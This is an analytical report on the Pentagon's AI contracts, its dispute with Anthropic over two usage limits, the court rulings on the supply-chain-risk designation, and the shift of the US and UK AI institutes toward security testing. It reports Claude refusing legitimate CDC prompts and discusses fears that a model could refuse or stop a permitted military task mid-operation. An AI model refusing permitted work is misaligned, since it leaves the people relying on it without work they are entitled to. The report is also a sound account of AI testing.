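The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The pages cover the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and some later amendments. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) found that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

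An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. This supports OpenAI's statement that its staff would be involved, although the clause has them help the government use the system, not police its use. A section on "System Oversight" might cover that, but the government blacked out all of it. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section. This is weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks.

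Another version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". According to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), OpenAI said that the document was an early draft from the department, that the company had rejected the language, and that the signed contract did not contain it. The Pentagon also said it was a draft.

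Some evidence casts doubt on this account. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A separate document signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

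The February paper shows that OpenAI signed some version of P00003, but not which one, and agencies sometimes release the wrong file, so none of this proves that OpenAI agreed to the clause. Publishing the signed text would settle that. (Biddle discloses that The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.) But OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, so the Pentagon was trying to loosen the technical limits as well as the written ones.

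### AI in the war on Iran

Contract terms may differ from how soldiers use AI. The United States and Israel attacked Iran less than a day after Altman announced OpenAI's deal, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reported, so the new terms are unlikely to have governed AI use in the first strikes.

In the best-documented case, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Anthropic's models in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification". It did so even though Hegseth had already banned them. If an officer made the final choice of targets, this use would resemble the first version of the example above, and would not have crossed the line Anthropic was then defending, against fully autonomous weapons.

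The public does not know how much the model contributed to any particular strike, how closely people checked its output, or whether it had any part in the American strike that killed about 120 schoolchildren on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether his company's tools had been used in that strike. A company that cannot see how the armed forces use its model can hardly enforce its limits on that use. The OpenAI engineers working inside the military might reduce this problem if they are free to report what they see.

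### Legality as the only test

In both the lawful-use term and the torture memos, officials made legality the only question. Norms usually require more than the law does, and this approach drops those additional requirements.

The differences matter more, though. Bush's lawyers had to reinterpret the law because torture was a crime, but Hegseth's lawyers didn't, because no statute stopped the armed forces from using a language model to find targets or from buying location data. The Pentagon removed a private limit that was stricter than the law and left the law unchanged. This makes the change easier to defend than the torture programme, and Hegseth could announce it openly.

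OpenAI's weapons clause is closer to the memos in one respect, because the wording of the company's public red line has stayed firm while its scope now depends on someone else's policy. OpenAI still describes the red line as a refusal to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract applies it only where existing rules require human control. Unlike with the memos, the company published these conditions itself, so readers could compare them with the promise.

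### Who should set the limits?

Trump made the government's case in his June order, which traces the public's trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from democratic elections through civilian leaders to the troops. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. A developer with a veto over military operations would have power over life and death without answering to the public, and its views might change with its owners.

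There is also a practical argument for "any lawful use" terms. Soldiers need to know that an AI system will work when they rely on it, and a company that could switch it off in the middle of a battle would endanger them. If suppliers set different rules, officers would also have to guess which model they may use for what. Trump still limited use by requiring AI systems to be reliable and controllable, prohibiting unlawful surveillance, and making commanders accountable for compliance.

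This argument is strong against a company that secretly changes its rules or cuts off a system without warning. It is weaker against a limit both sides agree to in advance, because the government can read the contract and buy elsewhere. Under a negotiated limit, the elected government also still makes its own decisions, though it has one fewer tool.

Democratic control also requires elected officials to set limits that others can see. The Pentagon wrote the rule on human judgment itself, and outsiders saw the contracts only after a lawsuit. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote that Trump's order paid only "lip service" to civil liberties. An appeal to existing law is least convincing where lawmakers have not yet addressed what AI makes possible, as with bought data.

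Congress could do much to answer these objections. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write into law both the requirement for human judgment and the review process, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The bill would also ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

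If these rules became law, they would automatically apply to every contract with a lawful-use term, including those of suppliers that never wanted limits, which a single company's ban cannot do. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and its protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in several rival bills. The House version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its own directive, and the Arms Control Association was unsure whether the Senate's rules would get through Congress.

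## How the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for keeping two limits

Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" term, and in March 2026 the Pentagon excluded the company's model, Claude, from its systems as a danger to national security. President Trump had already told every federal agency to stop using it. These measures went well beyond the ordinary loss of a customer whose terms a company refuses. Anthropic challenged them in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws.

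### The two limits

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months, and recorded no supply chain concern about it until March 2026. This history, most of it undisputed, comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026).

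Anthropic loosened its rules considerably. Its 2024 exceptions for government agencies kept the ban on malicious cyber operations, but by January 2026 its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to it "for all lawful uses", a term that Hegseth's January memorandum later made standard. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. From 4 December to 4 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and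 engineering.

Amodei gave several reasons for keeping the limits. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic added that dropping the limits would contradict its founding values. The argument about reliability could stop applying as models improve, but the others would not. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it wanted to.

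Both limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon kept to them. It could neither see what the military asked Claude to do nor block a request. The version of Claude for national security users recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

### Questions about the operation in Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts this from the appeals court's opinion. Michael later wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He said this made him doubt whether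 the software would keep working.

Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei had told it that the company did not object to the use. Lin noted that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or its morality, and that Michael did not describe any attempt to stop it. This is weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with a military operation, but officers planning the next one might reasonably have wanted to know why a supplier was asking.

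### The ultimatum and the orders

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic staff. Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, gave an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

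Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. That law, the basis of DX ratings, lets the government put its own orders first. It is less clear that the law could make a company sell a product on terms the company had never offered, and Hegseth did not try.

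Lin considered the two threats inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. They are consistent if the danger was the restrictions, which compulsion would have removed. But if Hegseth feared that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, it would make little sense to force the company to keep supplying the military.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

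Trump responded on Truth Social the next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the transition.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations.

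Civilian agencies acted within days. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, the Treasury ended its use of Claude, and the agency that supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did the same. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) said in its appeals court brief that it did not receive the determination until 19 March, although it had received a notice on 4 March.

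### Michael's memo

Hegseth announced the designation before his department had written down the grounds for it. Michael set them out in a four-page memo dated Monday 2 March, one business day after the announcement. In the case before Lin, the memo was the government's entire rationale.

Michael argued that a manageable business disagreement had grown into an unacceptable threat. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and had then claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also wrote that the company had used the talks for publicity, become "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned the use of its technology during military operations. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle.

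The claim about an approval role goes back to a meeting on 4 December. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack would see it differently, because he might have to phone a company executive before using a system he already had. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the limits themselves.

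The warning about a battle proved unfounded. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. During the lawsuit, the government stopped relying on the warning and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

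Michael's conduct also fits badly with his memo. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, he told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and each sends challenges to a different court, as the law firm Jones Walker explained.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
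|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence procurement law that Congress drafted in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The disputed verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

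Lin had suspended the measures before her on 26 March, and in August she ruled against the government on nearly every claim. She found that the designation did not fit the first statute, which Congress aimed at covert acts such as inserting malicious code into a system. Anthropic had stated its position openly and asked for it in a contract. Officials had also skipped required steps. Hegseth never told Congress which milder measures he had considered, and Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

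Her most serious finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. If the company shows this, the government must then prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

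The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without going public. Lin rejected this because the two limits had been in force for about two years without anyone in the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Officials first raised that concern after newspapers had reported the dispute, and they imposed the penalties the day after Amodei's public statement. Trump, Hegseth and Michael had also complained about how Anthropic talked. Lin also ruled that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before acting.

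Anthropic lost on one of its main arguments, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court took the opposite view of the second designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. The definition, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "deny" a product's function, and Anthropic could do that by training a new version of Claude to refuse a military task.

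Katsas agreed that advocating AI safety is protected speech, but he found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. He thought the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic later put its objections to Hegseth, who rejected them on 3 June. He also wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower law.

The two courts therefore do not disagree about what the older statute means, but they do disagree about the Pentagon's motive. Both had Michael's memo, which Lin took as evidence that the Pentagon was punishing criticism and Katsas took as evidence of a dispute over terms.

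Who appointed the judges may explain some of this. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* pointed out in April. But the first President Bush appointed Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, so the split did not follow party lines exactly.

### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

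Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words around it. Because the same list includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she concluded that manipulation must also be intentionally subversive and deceptive. Lawyers often read lists this way. If a sign forbids visitors to bring "knives, guns or other dangerous articles" into a building, few people would think it applies to hot coffee.

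*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an online case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, says Henderson argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. This is the reverse of her view, probably because the summary accidentally omits a "not". In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes from her opinion, she wrote that the law does not cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

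Her reading avoids a practical problem. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so if honest training counts as manipulation, the law could cover every AI supplier and let the secretary choose which to exclude. Katsas could answer that the secretary must still find a risk to national security. But courts rarely second-guess such findings, and the one against Anthropic rested largely on a four-page memo.

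Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what counts as a risk.

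On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion stays in force until the court acts.

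### The Pentagon's case on reliability

Anthropic and the Pentagon agree that language models are unpredictable. Amodei treated this as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon treats it as a reason to be careful about who trains the models it depends on.

Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Testers can't take a model apart as an engineer would a radio. They mostly have to give it prompts and look at the answers, and no set of prompts will cover everything that happens in a war.

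Suppose a ship's crew relies on a model to help direct its guns against incoming drones. In every test, an officer approved each shot. In battle there are too many drones for an officer to do that, so the crew lets the system fire under supervision, which Directive 3000.09 permits for defending a ship. If the developer has trained the model to stay out of autonomous weapons, it might then refuse for the first time. Katsas called the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" a "deeply sobering prospect", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

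Refusals do obstruct legitimate government work. In 2025 Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody has suggested the refusals were deliberate. But an unintended refusal would be just as bad for the ship as a deliberate one.

The Pentagon could keep a version of a model it has tested and never update it, but it would then fall behind adversaries that did update theirs. Katsas wrote that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". So it has to accept new versions from the developer and trust that they don't contain added limits the Pentagon disapproves of. Anthropic had openly said that some lawful uses were unacceptable to it, which gave the Pentagon a reason to wonder whether the company might add such limits.

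The Pentagon could not have solved this problem by ending its own contract with Anthropic, because other contractors build Claude into the products they sell to the military. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without first examining every contractor's use of Claude. The possible harms were also very unequal. When the same three judges declined in April to suspend the exclusion, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during a war.

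The case also has support outside the government. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer agrees with her that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

These are good reasons to change suppliers but weaker reasons to single out Anthropic, because every large model is opaque and every supplier trains its own. The government conceded before Lin that Claude itself is no riskier than other models of this kind. OpenAI says it controls the filters on its Pentagon models, which in theory gives it more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more because OpenAI accepted the lawful-use term, but accepting it did not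 make OpenAI's models easier to inspect.

The government weakened its case on this point by telling Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract. If that was the real fear, Anthropic's acceptance of the term by the deadline should not have satisfied Hegseth.

### What happened to Claude's government work

OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on the day of Trump's order, and Google and xAI also have contracts for classified networks. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. In early March its chief information officer told all parts of the department to remove the company's products within 180 days, a deadline that passed at the start of September. Central Command still used Claude in the first weeks of the war on Iran, and Hegseth had required Anthropic to keep providing it for up to six months.

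For other companies, the legal exclusion is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. In the spring, the Justice Department told Lin's court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The 2018 law's exclusion applies to Pentagon work on covered systems, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*.

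The effect may be wider in practice. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that, after the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. For a contractor, dropping Claude everywhere is simpler than keeping track of which projects use it.

Even so, the government kept talking to Anthropic. On 7 April, after briefing senior officials, the company announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity. On 17 April, Amodei and the White House discussed working together on Mythos. The National Security Agency and NASA started using the model around then, according to news reports cited in the Northern District of California order.

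The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had excluded Anthropic a month earlier. This difference in treatment may be reasonable, since looking for software flaws is unlike choosing targets and a refusal would do less harm, but the government gave Lin no evidence to explain it. If officials could judge that Mythos was safe enough for one sensitive purpose, they could presumably have judged each use of Claude separately too. Relations with the White House also continued after the September ruling, and Anthropic joined Trump's voluntary safety accord four days later.

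### What the penalties were for

Whether penalties now fall on those who keep a norm depends on which of the government's measures count as penalties.

| Measure | Could any customer do this? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the Pentagon's own contracts | Yes | Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers |
| Keeping Claude out of contractors' military work | Partly, since a customer can specify what goes into a product, but not with an official finding of a security risk | Unlawful under the older law, upheld under the 2018 law |
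| Barring Anthropic from every federal agency | No, because each agency is a separate customer with its own needs | Lin found it was unlawful retaliation |
| Forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic | No | The government conceded that it had no legal basis |
| Compelling supply under the Defense Production Act | No | Hegseth threatened it but did not use it |

The first measure is not really a penalty, because a buyer that wants unrestricted use can decline a restricted product, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. If the Pentagon had stopped there, the case would show only that a company can lose a sale by keeping a limit, as Google found when it gave up Project Maven.

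The government-wide ban and the ban on private business were punishments. Neither had much to do with the reliability of weapons, since Trump's order covered agencies with no military role and Hegseth's covered commercial dealings that involved no military system. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban in court, but it would not agree to an order blocking it.

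Excluding Claude from contractors' military work is harder to classify. The Pentagon has an interest in what its systems contain, and a court has upheld the decision. But Hegseth could have told contractors to replace Claude without designating Anthropic, an American company, a national security risk under a law that also covers sabotage. Reuters called the designation unprecedented, and it goes further than the treatment of dissenters in the torture case.

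The courts' disagreement about motive also affects what other companies should conclude. If Lin is right that the government punished Anthropic mainly for defending its limits in public, a quieter company might have lost only the contract. If Katsas is right, refusing was enough to bring the penalty. The three judges had already written in April that the "impetus for the determination" was Anthropic's refusal, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). So the ruling that clears the government of retaliation is also the better evidence that it penalised Anthropic for keeping its limits. On Lin's reading, the government penalised public defence of those limits, which also weakens norms because they last only while people are willing to defend them openly.

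Whether Anthropic's limits were a norm is less certain. Hegseth said no other vendor had raised these concerns. But OpenAI published red lines on the same two subjects the day after Trump's order, so at least two leading developers thought they should be seen to have such limits. The Pentagon also disclaimed both uses in February, when its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

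If Parnell meant what he said, Anthropic's limits would have prevented very little that the Pentagon planned to do, and the dispute was mainly over who had the final decision. OpenAI's experience fits this. It kept its red lines as public commitments, tied the one on weapons to existing law and policy, and got the contract. The government penalised a developer for reserving the final decision, which is narrower than penalising anyone who disapproves of autonomous weapons. But a developer that cannot reserve the final decision can only give its opinion on what the limits should be.

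Anthropic is also an awkward example of a company keeping a norm. In 2023 it banned "battlefield management applications", but by the time of the dispute it had given up nearly all of its restrictions on military use, and the Pentagon was penalising it for keeping the last two.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from military contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had already suspended most of the measures by then. Even if Anthropic can survive such a penalty, the penalty may deter smaller companies that could not. Several trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

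Henderson predicted that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. If the full court leaves the September ruling in place, the Pentagon will be able to use the 2018 law against other suppliers that insist on a limit, without having to show that they mean any harm.

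## How government AI safety institutes were turned toward security

In spring 2026, the Commerce Department had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models, while the Pentagon was removing those models from its own systems as a danger to national security. The office that ran the testing began as the US AI Safety Institute. It and its British counterpart dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. A government can easily rename an institute, so it matters more which harms the institute tests for, how many models it examines and how much it tells the public.

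### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", because other programmes in his department dealt with those.

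Kyle also gave the institute new work. He set up a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He listed its defence and intelligence partners, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. His main reason was a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. He gave no figures for this trend, though it was something the institute could measure.

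In Munich, Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Critics such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that leaving out bias meant neglecting harms the government had promised to tackle. The critics were right about the founding remit, which included harm to society. A model that marks down women when screening job applications harms society, but few people would call it a security risk.

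The institute probably gave up less than they feared, because its best-known tests had never measured bias. In December 2024 it and its American counterpart tested the cyber, biological and software skills of OpenAI's o1 model. Kyle also kept the risk of losing control of AI within the institute's remit. He warned Onwurah that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

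AISI's later work mostly supports what Kyle said. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research into making advanced AI systems do what people intend. In December 2025 its researchers published experiments with nearly 77,000 participants in *Science* on how well chatbots change political opinions. This research concerns harm to society and is fairly close to the questions about speech that Kyle had set aside.

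Much of what AISI publishes is about cyberattacks. In 2026 it compared two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on short tasks at four levels of difficulty and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. On 1 December it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

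AISI also disclosed three things that made the test easier than a real attack: the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A security agency that cared only about secrecy would have been unlikely to publish these details, especially the error.

Even so, the institute has moved closer to the security services. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director, according to *Transformer*'s "Making CAISI the AI agency we need". *Transformer* reported that the institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart.

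### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The American institute nearly disappeared. In February 2025, Fortune reported on feared layoffs at NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology defended the institute by answering the argument about competition, saying that eliminating it "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive".

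On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He then gave the centre a list of tasks that were mostly about national security. According to the Commerce Department, CAISI would

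- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- assess American and adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition;
- look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems;
- help industry develop voluntary standards, especially for security;
- resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensure American dominance of international standards.

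Testing whether AI models could help with weapons and cyberattacks was not new. The work on adversaries and competition was a clear change of emphasis, and opposing foreign regulation is an unusual task for a body that measures danger. The list omits bias and other harms to society. It also omits loss of human control, although "such as" leaves room for it. The word "demonstrable" could exclude dangers that nobody has yet observed, and many people saw loss of control as one of these in 2025.

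Lutnick did not name a new threat. His complaint about censorship resembles the Republican campaign against Biden's AI order, so a change of government explains his wording better than security pressure does. Kyle's government had also taken office recently, in July 2024, but he did not attack his predecessors' approach.

CAISI kept some of the old institute's expertise. Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on aligning language models, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, according to *Transformer*. In an overview from March 2026, NIST (2026) divided CAISI's testing into four kinds:

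- general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics;
- dual-use skills in cyber, chemistry and biology;
- "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese models;
- the resistance of AI agents to attacks.

The centre's funding did not grow much. Congress gives it $10 million a year, the same amount it set aside for the original institute in 2024. A government technology fund lent it another $10 million over two years, bringing its 2026 budget to about $15 million.

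In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. *Transformer* attributed this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the centre still had only an acting director in November.

In autumn 2026 the centre got a third name, to match Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's tasks in almost the same words used in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

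### Testing agreements and the count of 40

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the agreements allow government testers to evaluate models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could have carried out the request. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

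The original institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. A spokesperson told *Axios* that both agreements continued in updated form, so CAISI now had access to models from five leading American companies. *Axios* called this a "sharp change" for a White House that had prioritised fast innovation without guardrails.

CAISI also announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is a lot for a small office, but the number is hard to interpret because it combines work done before and after release, and NIST did not break it down by company, country or type of risk. The evaluations could range from quick checks of coding ability to thorough studies of biological risk.

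The Commerce Department soon removed a section about the agreements from its website without explanation, according to *Transformer*. In early December the announcement was also missing from NIST's list of the centre's news and publications. Two people familiar with CAISI told *Transformer* in July that the testing had continued.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Reports differ on the date and terms of Trump's order on reviewing models before release, partly because there were two versions. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), published the day Trump signed the final text, says the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. According to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, and the signed order allows up to 30.

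Executive Order 14409 is dated 2 June and appeared in the Federal Register on 5 June. It is separate from Trump's June order on AI in the national security agencies. Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to do two things.

The first was to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides, after consulting others, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

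The second was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as covered, give it access for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. In the official text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which could be well before the public can use it. News reports often describe this instead as access for 30 days before release.

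Trump ruled out using these provisions to create any mandatory licensing or preclearance, so developers can decline to take part without breaking a rule. Biden's revoked order was stronger in this respect because it provided for compulsory reports. But those reports were to cover only test results, whereas Trump's framework can give the government the model itself.

The order is narrower than CAISI's own remit. It measures only cyber capabilities, so a model mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be "covered". It also gives CAISI no role by name. The agencies must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director, but the NSA makes the decision.

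The administration finished the framework by early August and kept it secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The order did not require officials to publish the framework, although they could have done so without revealing the classified benchmarks. Semafor reported that firms that had not attended the briefing might stay out because they knew too little about the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

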